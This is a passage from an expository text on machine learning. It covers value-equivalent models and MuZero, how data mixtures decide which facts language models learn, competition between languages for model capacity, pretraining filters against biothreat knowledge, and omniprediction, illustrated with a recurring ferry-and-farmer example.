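Each day the ferry either runs, has its engine repaired or has its rudder repaired. It earns 1 on days it runs and nothing otherwise. Any repair takes a day, and the ferry always runs the next day. The operator chooses between a fast and a slow timetable, which lead to different breakdowns. Her model is too simple to get all the chances right because it has only one adjustable number for each timetable, the chance of an engine repair. It splits the remaining probability equally between running and a rudder repair.

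| Chances for the day after a running day | Running | Engine repair | Rudder repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, fast timetable | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Maximum likelihood, fast timetable | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Value equivalent, fast timetable | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All three, slow timetable | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The operator doesn't care which part breaks, so a good model for her only has to get the chance of running right. Suppose she values a running day at 7 and a day in repair at 6, with a discount factor of 0.9. The Bellman operator then gives a running day a value of 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.85 under the fast timetable and 6.76 under the slow one. The value-equivalent model gives the same two figures. The maximum-likelihood model gives 6.67 for the fast timetable, so she would choose the slow one and run on 62.5% of days instead of 66.7%.

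The value-equivalent model has infinite log loss because it assigns zero probability to engine repairs, which follow 40% of running days. Maximum likelihood therefore can't select it, even though it is within the system's capacity and leads to the best decision. But the mechanic who stocks engine parts would prefer the maximum-likelihood model, because it gives the exact rate of engine failure. If he relied on the value-equivalent model, he would have no parts.

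Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on three standard problems: moving through a grid of four rooms, catching a falling ball with a paddle, and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data from an agent that acted at random, trained models of various sizes with each method, and used each model to plan. In the four-rooms and ball-catching tests, with true value functions as the target, the value-equivalent models led to better plans at every size, and the advantage was greatest for the smallest models. They also generally did much better when the target functions were drawn from those the agent could represent, including on the cart problem, where the models were neural networks. The researchers tested both methods on the task the value-equivalent models had been trained for, so the results don't show which method would be more useful for another task.

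### Proper value equivalence and MuZero

The original criterion requires a model to be right at every single step. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax this. They require only that each policy in a stated set has the same total value in the model as in reality:

*ṽ*π = *v*π for every policy π in the set,

where *ṽ*π is the value function according to the model. Errors in individual steps are allowed if they cancel out. In the four-rooms problem, one such model let the agent move diagonally between squares, which the real rules forbid, but every policy still had its correct value.

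Many models usually meet this criterion even when the set includes every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in reality. The clouds in a model can move in any way, as long as they don't affect the reward. So for a fixed reward, a system can ignore much of the world and lose nothing. But someone has to fix the reward first, which is an open choice of purpose.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a program from the company DeepMind that matched the strongest earlier program at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on Atari video games. MuZero plans by searching through possible sequences of moves with a learned model. Its training never asks the model to predict the next board or screen. The model only has to predict rewards, values and which moves the search will favour. Leaving out the last of these, *Proper Value Equivalence* writes the loss from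 one starting point as

Σ [(*V*ₖ − *v*(*z*ₖ))² + (*r*ₖ − *r̃*(*z*ₖ))²], summing over the steps *k* that the model looks ahead.

Here *z*ₖ is the model's internal state after *k* steps, *v* and *r̃* are the value and reward it predicts there, and *V*ₖ and *r*ₖ are the targets from real play.

Under a mild assumption, reducing this loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy MuZero is currently following. The guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues therefore had a version of MuZero also predict values for policies it had followed earlier in training. This produced a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

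### When the goal changes after training

Suppose the boatyard starts charging the ferry operator 2 for each engine repair. The fast timetable now earns her an average of 0.13 a day, and the slow one earns 0.375. Her value-equivalent model still contains no engine repairs under the fast timetable, so planning with it still leads her to choose the fast one. The maximum-likelihood model, which led to the wrong choice before, now leads to the right one. The value-equivalent model was perfect for her old goal, but more planning with it won't help her now, because it doesn't contain the information she needs.

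She could have avoided this by requiring value equivalence for both goals, but no setting of her simple model achieves it. For the fast timetable, the model can give the correct chance of running or the correct chance of an engine repair, but not both.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured a milder version of the problem in real systems. They kept the reward the same and tested how well MuZero's model could evaluate policies other than the one it was trained on. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted the rewards of MuZero's own behaviour almost perfectly a few steps ahead, but their errors grew over longer stretches. Errors were also larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was less likely to take. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models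 from early in training were inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents later learned.

He and colleagues then removed the learned guide that steers MuZero's search towards familiar moves, leaving the search to rely on the model alone. Planning still worked to some extent for the cart. It failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout, although the same kind of search worked far better with the true rules in place of the learned model. This weakness doesn't normally show because the guide keeps the search where the model is accurate.

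A new goal usually calls for a new policy, so a MuZero-style model should do at least as badly with a new goal as with a new policy. But He and colleagues didn't change the reward, and they didn't compare their models with ones trained to predict pixels or embeddings. Any model trained on one policy's experience will be less accurate in situations that policy avoids, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the error comes from the prediction target and how much from the data. He and colleagues suspect that richer targets would help when data is scarce, but leave that for others to test.

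Joint-embedding models are designed for goals that change. The robot planner described in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses the goal only at planning time. It predicts the embeddings that different actions would lead to and compares them with the goal's embedding, so a new task requires a new goal but no retraining. *Vision-Predictor-Action* reports that after training on a modest amount of robot data, V-JEPA 2, a large model of this type, could handle objects in tasks it had not been specifically trained for, though it has to search through many possible actions before each move.

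This flexibility extends only to goals that the embedding can express. If the encoder has dropped the lamp, two pictures that differ only in the lamp's colour have the same embedding. When the ferry operator gives the planner a goal picture with a green lamp, a red lamp will match it equally well. Pendharkar's result suggests that further training with a few reward labels would bring the lamp back, but somebody must first know that it matters. In that test, the model that used reward labels also dropped the features that had no effect on the reward, so another change of goal could cause the same problem. Pixel reconstruction kept all of those features, because the images were simple enough for the model to keep everything.

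## How the training data mixture decides what gets learned

After choosing a loss function and a prediction target, builders still have to choose the training data. An average loss counts a fact each time it appears, so the data mixture works like a set of weights. If a language model for the valley is trained on 90% web pages and 10% local almanacs, it may learn almost nothing from the almanacs.

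### Facts that a model never learns

Gu, Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this with invented people in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording. They then trained language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted its completion as correct only if it matched the answer exactly. Random guesses would be right about 0.4% of the time.

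A model with 410 million parameters was trained on text that included biographies of 1.28 million people. It recalled almost none of the biographical facts when the mixing ratio, which is the biographies' share of the training text, was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. At 0.4, it recalled about 80% of them. Averaged over three runs, a 70-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 320,000 people improved less abruptly as the ratio rose.

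| Mixing ratio | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed ratio, small models recalled almost nothing, but accuracy quickly rose above 60% once models passed a certain size.

Training for longer barely helped at low ratios. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 for 16 times the usual length. Its accuracy was still near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. So a model can train on a person's biography thousands of times without learning it, if the rest of the data is large enough.

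The effect also occurs with rules that carry over to new cases, which *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) distinguishes from isolated facts. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line through two points. In one typical run, the model saw fewer than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of randomly chosen ones, so it must have learned the method.

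### Why there is a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing a well-trained model to a knapsack that holds *M* bits and is filled with the information that reduces the average loss most. Allen-Zhu and Li found in earlier experiments that language models store about 2 bits per parameter, so *M* grows in proportion to the model's size.

Web text contains a great many patterns, some much more useful for prediction than others. Suppose the lowest loss a model can reach on web text is

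*F*(*M*) = *C* + *A* / *M*^α,

where *C* is the loss that no model can remove, *A* is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls with size. One more bit spent on web text reduces this loss by about *A*α / *M*^(α+1), the slope of the curve. Web text makes up a share 1 − *r* of the mixture, so the overall loss falls by (1 − *r*) times that amount.

The invented biographies have no such patterns, because knowing one person's birth city doesn't help to predict another's. If each fact comes up with frequency *p* within the biographies, one bit spent on it reduces the overall loss by *r* × *p*. Every fact has the same frequency, so this value stays the same until the model has stored them all. Spending capacity on the facts is therefore worthwhile only if

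*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × *A*α / *M*^(α+1).

The left side is the fact's frequency in the whole mixture. When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, so a model learns a fact only if the fact's frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to

1 / *M*^(α+1).

Below the threshold, all the capacity goes to web text. Once a growing model passes it, every additional bit goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all, which is why accuracy rises suddenly.

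Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 for their web text, so doubling a model's capacity should lower the threshold by a factor of 2^1.283, or about 2.4. If a fact must appear once in every million tokens for a model with one billion parameters to learn it, once in 2.4 million should be enough for a model with two billion, and once in about 14 million for a model with eight billion.

In this knapsack problem, the model can store part of a dataset, whereas the choice between rain and wind was all-or-nothing. Extra capacity therefore leaves nobody worse off, but it may not help people whose facts are still below the threshold.

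To test the prediction, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies, and mixed them into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size, they measured the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold fell with size as the theory predicts, with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the predicted 1.283. At the measured rate, doubling the capacity lowers the threshold by a factor of 2.2.

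They also tested released models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about facts of varying popularity. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they estimated it roughly from monthly views of the related Wikipedia page. The popularity a fact needed for 60% accuracy generally fell as a power of model size, though at different rates in different families. This supports the general pattern more than the exact exponent. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which compared models of various sizes and designs trained on the same data, likewise found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed on rare ones.

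Real sources are less uniform than the invented biographies. Wikipedia, for instance, contains both simple facts and difficult theories, so a model's overall accuracy on it may rise smoothly even if each item has its own threshold for being learned.

### Whose facts to keep

If every fact in a small source appears too rarely for a model to learn, developers can delete some of the facts so that the rest appear more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model. They kept the biographies' share of the training text at 0.2 but included fewer people, so each remaining person appeared more often.

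| People kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.42% |
| 62.5% | 1.22% |
| 56.25% | 39.81% |
| 50% | 37.46% |
| 25% | 23.53% |

The model trained on a quarter of the people scored just under 25%, so these scores appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including those left out. If so, the model trained on 56.25% of the people learned roughly 70% of the facts about them. When 62.5% were kept, each person appeared slightly too rarely in the training data, and the model learned almost nothing about anyone.

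For the biographies, deleting nearly half the people involved almost no trade-off between purposes. The model trained on everyone had learned almost nothing about the deleted people, and the model trained without them learned most of the facts about the rest. Loss on web text rose by about 0.02, which may have left other users slightly worse off, but it rose as much in the 62.5% run, where the model learned hardly any biographies.

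The choice of whom to keep is harder to defend on evidence alone, because the results show that some people must be left out of the training data but give no reason to keep one person rather than another. Gu and colleagues chose at random. A developer could have kept the valley's residents, or only the ferry operator's customers, and reached about the same score. None of these models would be better than another for every purpose.

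Stating facts in shorter text can make them appear more often in the training data without removing any people from it. Gu and colleagues continued training a partly trained model on a mixture that was 10% Wikipedia biographies, covering about 275,000 people. Keeping a random half of the people quadrupled the number of facts learned. Keeping everyone and adding brief records of their names, birth dates and occupations increased it by a factor of up to 20. But they tested only birth dates, which the brief records contain. Someone who wants to know what a composer wrote might not benefit, so developers who add such records are choosing which kinds of facts to favor instead of which people.

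Developers can also use a formula to select the training data. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that whenever the training data contains more facts than a model can hold, the model stores fewer than it has room for. Talwar's conference abstract adds that the problem is worse when some facts are much more common than others. Their remedy uses only the training loss to limit the number of facts in the data and even out their frequencies. Developers don't have to pick topics by hand, but maximizing the number of stored facts gives an obscure fact the same weight as one that thousands of people look up.

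### What developers count as success

Developers of large models usually set the mixture by optimizing some measure of success. DoReMi (2023), an influential early method, minimizes the worst excess loss in any domain (one source or type of text), as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) explains. Excess loss is the model's loss minus a reference model's loss, which adjusts for some text being harder to predict.

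Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 on weather reports and 1.5 on ferry notices, while the reference model's losses are 2.9 and 1.2. The excess is 0.1 for weather and 0.3 for ferries, so the method gives ferry notices more weight. This helps whichever domain is furthest behind the reference model, but somebody has to draw the boundaries between domains. If the developers put ferry notices in the same domain as bus timetables, good predictions about buses can offset bad ones about ferries in the domain's average loss. The method's weights can also swing widely during training and may take much of the data to settle.

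Many current methods for choosing a data mixture aim for high scores on chosen tests. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) covers techniques based on regression, scaling laws and Bayesian optimization, as well as some that adjust the mixture during training. *Olmix* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which developers train many small models on different mixtures, test each one, and fit a formula that predicts the scores from the mixture. They then train the large model on the mixture with the best predicted result. The mixtures ranked in much the same order when tested with 30-million-parameter models as with billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

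Gu and colleagues warn that small models can be a poor guide to what a large one will learn from a small source, because the source's facts may appear too rarely for the small model to learn but often enough for the large one. Both findings can be right, since a 30-million-parameter model may predict which mixture gives the best results on broad tests without predicting anything about which rare facts a large model will learn.

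*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, shows the effect of such a procedure. The optimized mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software text than the web does. In trials with billion-parameter models, it lowered the average loss across 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte of text. The loss rose on 13 of the tasks, though never by more than 0.035. This trade favours some purposes over others, though most users would probably welcome it. When the developers changed the tests to emphasize question answering, mathematics or code, the procedure produced mixtures that favoured those skills.

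Researchers made some choices before they optimized anything. The Olmo developers fixed the mixture at 75% web text and 25% code while they optimized the balance between programming languages. The result favoured Python over Java. *LinMix* (2026) optimized one mixture for science questions, another for common-sense questions about everyday situations, and a third for two common-sense tests together.

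*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) opens with the claim that "every data selection method inherently has a target" and measures what is lost by choosing one. Researchers at Apple ranked web documents by their similarity to the questions in a benchmark, kept the top tenth of the text, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on it. The table shows some of the scores.

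| Data chosen to resemble | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU (57 academic and other subjects) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| Ten benchmarks together | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

Guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so the model trained on text resembling HellaSwag learned little that helped on MMLU. Targeting ten benchmarks together was a much better compromise. The resulting model scored less than 2 points lower on HellaSwag than a model targeting only HellaSwag, and about 8 points lower on TriviaQA than one targeting only TriviaQA.

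Even ten benchmarks don't represent every purpose. In longer training runs, a model trained on data selected for all ten averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for a model trained with a standard quality filter. On 39 other tests, it averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3. When the researchers selected data for those 39 tests instead, the model did about as well as the standard one on both sets. The three methods' selections overlapped by only 19%, so they didn't identify a single body of "high-quality" text.

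Larger training runs needed less selective data. Small runs did best with the top 3% of the data, while runs with a thousand times as much computation did best with about 30%. This fits the threshold theory, in which larger models can use rarer material.

### Do languages compete for capacity?

Languages provide a good test of how much users' needs conflict, because somebody who reads only Swahili gains nothing directly from a model's better English. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. They modelled the loss on each language as

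*L* = *L*₀ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β,

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data in that language. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. If φ is positive, languages compete for capacity. If ψ is negative, they help one another, so each needs less data of its own.

The researchers found that φ was 0.11 and ψ was −0.04. This means that with four times as many languages, and the same model size and data per language, the part of the loss due to limited capacity rises by about 16% and the part due to limited data falls by about 5%. To add the languages without making the model worse at any existing one, developers need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, which is 32% less data per language. The languages do compete for capacity, but a moderately larger model can make up for it.

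The effects vary widely between pairs of languages, which the averages don't show. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto had significant negative effects when combined with every other language considered.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found less competition between languages. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 40% English text and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. The loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. But English's share was fixed, so the added languages took training text only from other non-English languages. Most of the added languages were also rare in the data. When the researchers gave rarer languages larger shares, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707. One possible explanation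 is that languages too rare to be worth learning take up little capacity. If so, the unchanged loss on English is weak evidence of how well the model served speakers of those languages.

Another experiment by Foroutan and colleagues separates competition for capacity from competition for data. When they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, its loss on other languages stayed fairly steady until English made up about 40% of the text, and got worse once English reached half. But when they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, loss on those languages didn't get worse even when English reached 60%. So at this scale, English raised the loss on other languages mainly by replacing text in those languages.

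Some specialized models show much stronger competition. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that convert informal spelling into standard spelling. On average, performance on a language peaked when a model covered two or three languages and had fallen by about 40% with twelve. When the researchers held the total amount of data fixed instead of letting it grow, the fall was 52%. More data therefore didn't remove the problem, but the experiment can't separate the effects of too few parameters, interference between languages, and less training on each language.

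*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about capacity. It added languages to models that read text as images, while keeping the data and computation for each language constant. Scores on the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks. A larger model recovered the losses and had the best score on every benchmark, so its users didn't have to give up some languages to gain others.

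In principle, languages may compete little for a model's capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to represent languages equally well grows only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore takes no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof covers how a model arranges its embeddings, but not the parameters needed to store each language's vocabulary. The embeddings of real models still got worse as languages were added, and how much worse depended on the data, the computation and the evaluation method. Better training might therefore reduce some of the competition without a larger model.

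### Leaving knowledge out on purpose

Developers sometimes remove text because they don't want a model to learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They removed documents about biology that could contribute to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version used a classifier to review flagged documents in the final stage, where it dropped about half as many as the stricter filter.

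On questions about the removed topics, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

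Some users may still have lost something that those tests didn't measure. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need the same virology that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately because they wanted to keep that knowledge, and they deliberately removed too much rather than too little. This kind of filtering is meant to make the model worse for some purposes, and it is justified by the harm it might prevent, so neither its effect nor its justification is neutral.

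A more precise filter can reduce the harm to other users. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. In their largest models, token filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000.

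Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew. This is somewhat surprising, since larger models can learn rarer facts and might learn more from text the filter missed. They measured effectiveness against unfiltered models, which also improve with size, so a large filtered model could still know more medicine than a small one.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer well when a relevant passage was included with each question. This ability is a weakness in an open-weight model, because an attacker could connect it to a search tool. A company that controls access to its model could use the same ability to help the vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of the omitted material for trusted users only, which would leave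 the company to decide whom to trust.

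## Whether one predictor can serve every purpose

The argument that no improvement is neutral relies on premise (3), that different choices serve different purposes. A branch of learning theory offers a way to avoid one of those choices, the loss function. The builders train a predictor to forecast probabilities without settling on a loss function, and each user later applies their own to the forecasts.

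### Learning first and choosing the loss later

Training a predictor to minimise one loss can discard information needed to minimise another. Suppose a front misses the valley 40% of the time and otherwise brings between 8 and 10 millimetres of rain, with every amount in that range equally likely. The mean, 5.4 millimetres, is the forecast that minimises expected squared error, while the median, about 8.3 millimetres, minimises expected absolute error. Someone who has only one of these numbers can't work out the other.

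This example is adapted from Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, who propose a different procedure:

1. Learn one predictor *f*, which gives each input *x* a probability *f*(*x*) that some yes-or-no outcome *y* will occur.
2. After training, let a user choose any loss ℓ from a stated family.
3. Turn each forecast into an action with a simple rule *k*, which depends on the loss but needs no more data. In essence, the user takes the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability.
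4. Compare the user's average loss with that of the best rule in a fixed comparison class. The best rule can be different for each loss.

The predictor is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss in the family and every rule *c* in the class,

E[ℓ(*y*, *k*(*f*(*x*)))] ≤ E[ℓ(*y*, *c*(*x*))] + δ,

where δ is a small allowance. In one of Gopalan and colleagues' examples, the same estimate of whether someone has an infectious disease could inform two decisions, whether they may go for a walk and whether they may work in a nursing home. A mistake costs far more in the second case.

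The true probabilities would pass this test with no allowance, for any losses and any comparison class. A user's expected loss from an action depends only on how likely the outcome is, so a user who knows the true probability can pick the best action, and no rule based on the same input can do better. But in general, nobody can learn the true probabilities from limited data.

### Two thresholds and one forecast

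Suppose the farmer and the ferry operator both worry about storms. Covering the hay costs the farmer 1, and a storm on uncovered hay costs 5, so the farmer should cover it when the chance of a storm is above 20%. Cancelling the day's crossings costs the operator 3, and sailing in a storm costs 6, so the operator should cancel when the chance is above 50%. Four kinds of day are equally common.

| Kind of day | Chance of a storm | Farmer | Ferry operator |
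|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling, cloudy | 80% | covers | cancels |
| Barometer falling, clear | 40% | covers | sails |
| Barometer steady, cloudy | 40% | covers | sails |
| Barometer steady, clear | 10% | leaves uncovered | sails |

The farmer and the operator respond differently to the same forecast, and each response is the best available for the person making it. A yes-or-no alert designed for the farmer would go off on the first three kinds of day. With that alert, the operator couldn't tell the 80% days from the 40% days and would do worse than with a barometer alone.

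| Source | Farmer's average cost | Operator's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.875 | 2.1 |
| Forecast from the barometer alone (60% or 25%) | 1 | 2.25 |
| Alert designed for the farmer | 0.875 | 2.4 |

The barometer forecast is an omnipredictor if the comparison class contains only rules that use the barometer. The best such rule for the farmer is to cover the hay every day, and the best for the operator is to cancel whenever the barometer falls. The forecast leads each of them to follow their best rule, though both would do better with the true probabilities.

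### Multicalibration as a substitute for the truth

A forecast is calibrated if storms occur on 60% of the days when it gives a 60% chance, and so on for every other number. *Multicalibration*, which comes from research on fairness, requires this to hold within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Gopalan and colleagues restate it for rules. Among the days that receive the same forecast, every rule *c* in the comparison class must satisfy

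|Cov(*c*(*x*), *y*)| ≤ α,

where Cov is the covariance and α is small. In other words, once the forecast is known, the rule's output should hardly vary with whether a storm comes.

The barometer forecast fails this test if the class includes rules about cloud. Half of the days with a falling barometer are cloudy, and storms occur on 80% of those cloudy days and 60% of all days with a falling barometer. The covariance between cloud and storms in this group is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. A standard training method would therefore split the group into cloudy and clear days, and it would stop splitting when no rule in the class had a sizeable covariance left.

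Multicalibration makes a forecast an omnipredictor for every convex loss that doesn't change too steeply. A loss is convex if an average of several actions never costs more than the average of their costs. To see why this works, take the days that share one forecast, and any competing rule:

1. Replace the rule's actions on stormy days with their average, and do the same for the other days. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the rule's average loss.
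2. Multicalibration means that the two averages are nearly equal, so replacing both with a single action adds little to the loss.
3. The best single action for these days is the one that suits the actual frequency of storms. That frequency is the forecast, so the user already takes this action.

The competing rule therefore can't do much better than the user. The condition on the forecast doesn't depend on a particular loss, so the builders don't need to know who will use the forecast.

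Sometimes two users' own best rules seem to conflict. Suppose the farmer's rule treats certain days as having less than a 20% chance of a storm, while the operator's rule treats the same days as having more than a 50% chance, so no forecast can agree with both. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) resolves such cases by checking how often the outcome occurred. If storms came on 30% of those days, both rules were wrong and the forecast should be 30%. The farmer then covers the hay and the operator sails, each against their own rule, and both are better off.

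### The cost in data

An omnipredictor for all bounded proper losses has to be close to the true probabilities if the comparison class is unlimited. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, if a forecast differs from the true probability by *e* on average, the worst-served user's shortfall is between *e*²/210 and 2*e*. Learning the true probabilities this closely can require an impractical amount of data. With ten inputs and no assumption except that the probability changes gradually, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data.

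A limited comparison class makes the task far easier. Halving the allowance δ then requires about four times as much data. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is also the best possible rate for a single loss, so leaving the loss unspecified requires very little extra data. Methods that go through multicalibration need somewhat more data, at least under the usual measure of calibration error, because multicalibration is stricter than omniprediction.

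### The cost in capacity

An omnipredictor sometimes has to be more complex than any rule it is compared with. In an example based on one from Gopalan and colleagues, the chance of a storm is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the readings of two instruments. The farmer, with a threshold of 20%, should act when *a* is more than a quarter of *b*. The operator, with a threshold of 50%, should act when *a* is more than *b*. On a graph of the two readings, the boundaries between acting and not acting are straight lines with different slopes, so no single linear rule can make both decisions.

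*Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) measures what this requires for one kind of predictor. A *score* is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as twice the humidity plus three times the fall in pressure, so it is a single number however many inputs there are. A *link* is a function that turns scores into probabilities. With one score, a monotone link never lowers the probability when the score rises.

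Hu, Tian and Yang earlier used roughly 1/δ² models of this kind together, or about 10,000 for an allowance of 0.01, and asked whether one would be enough. Bateni and colleagues prove that one is enough for yes-or-no outcomes, with no allowance. For every loss they study, the same score and monotone link do at least as well as the best linear rule for that loss whose weights stay within a set limit. This holds whatever the actual relation between the inputs and the outcome.

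The proof starts by fitting the best link for each possible set of weights, using squared error. A fixed-point theorem then gives a set of weights for which the fit puts an upper limit on the forecast's loss and the weights put a lower limit on every competitor's loss. The two limits are equal whichever loss the user chooses.

The theorem covers "matching" losses, which include versions of squared error and log loss. These losses rate a graded action and change smoothly with it, so they don't cover all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to sail. In the example with two instruments, applying different thresholds to a forecast based on one score gives only parallel boundaries, so the forecast can't match the best straight-line rule for both the farmer and the operator. The theorem therefore removes the conflict between many losses, but not between two people who each have a single sharp threshold.

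More possible outcomes can require more scores. Bateni and colleagues prove that, for *K* classes of outcome and *d* input features, min(*d*, *K* − 1) scores are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. For instance, a forecast of "dry", "rain" or "storm" from 20 readings needs at most two scores. The link has to use the scores jointly, so the probability of rain may depend on both.

In the worst case, every direction in the space of inputs matters equally. Let *m* be min(*d*, *K* − 1). A predictor with only *r* scores then has a shortfall equal to

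(*m* − *r*) / *m*

of the shortfall it would have with no scores at all. If four scores are necessary and the predictor has three, a quarter of the shortfall remains. A more elaborate link can't help, because the missing information is lost before the link does anything.

A day can be rainy or dry and windy or calm, which makes four possible combinations, so a forecast of both rain and wind may need three scores. If the model has room for only one, its builders again have to decide what to leave out, as in the original valley example. A single score can serve many people if they all care about the same yes-or-no event, but it may not if they care about different ones.

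The result also covers only the number of scores. Each score is an exact number, and the theorem doesn't bound how many bits the model needs to store it. Nor does it provide a fast way to find the weights. For two or three classes and sufficiently smooth losses, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but finding a good predictor may still take impractically long.

### Losses that no online forecaster can cover

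In each round of online prediction, a forecaster sees an input, makes a forecast and then learns the outcome. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best benchmark in the comparison class. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, prove that no online forecaster can guarantee sublinear regret for every bounded proper loss, even with only two benchmarks. For any forecaster and any number of rounds *T*, there is a sequence of inputs and outcomes, and a loss with values between 0 and 1, for which the expected regret is at least *T*/12.

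In their construction, the input is a reading *x*. One benchmark always forecasts *x*, and the other always forecasts *x* + ¼. The first reading is 0.375, the midpoint of the range from 1/3 to 5/12. A fair coin decides each outcome. The next reading is the midpoint of the lower half of the current range after a "yes", and of the upper half after a "no".

However the coin lands, some threshold in the final tiny range is below every reading that came before a "yes" and above every reading that came before a "no". A user with that threshold would have made no mistakes by following the first benchmark, and a user whose threshold is ¼ higher would have made none by following the second.

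The forecaster can't do well for both users. A forecast of at least ½ makes the user with the low threshold act, and a lower forecast makes the user with the high threshold hold back. In either case, that user will be wrong half the time, because the outcome is a coin toss.

This result depends on a worst-case sequence and on losses that can jump at any threshold. If the training and test cases are independent draws from the same source, Gibbs and Tibshirani's method covers all bounded proper losses, subject to a technical condition on ties. The impossibility also disappears if the benchmarks can output only a fixed, finite set of values. Real weather is probably somewhere between independent draws and a worst-case sequence, since it changes over the years but isn't chosen to make forecasts fail.

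A single forecaster can achieve low regret under many losses at once, even against a worst-case sequence. Liu and colleagues design one whose regret grows only as about *T*^(1/3) for every *mixable* proper loss. In terms of Schervish's weights on decision thresholds, a loss is mixable if its weight at every threshold is at most some fixed multiple of log loss's weight there. This includes the losses of people whose decisions are spread over many thresholds, but excludes the loss of someone who has only one.

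The same forecaster can also cover any finite list of bounded losses, with regret that grows as the square root of *T*. It can therefore serve both the farmer and the ferry operator if somebody names their thresholds in advance. For squared error and log loss, its regret doesn't grow with *T*.

### An omnipredictor can be wrong on average

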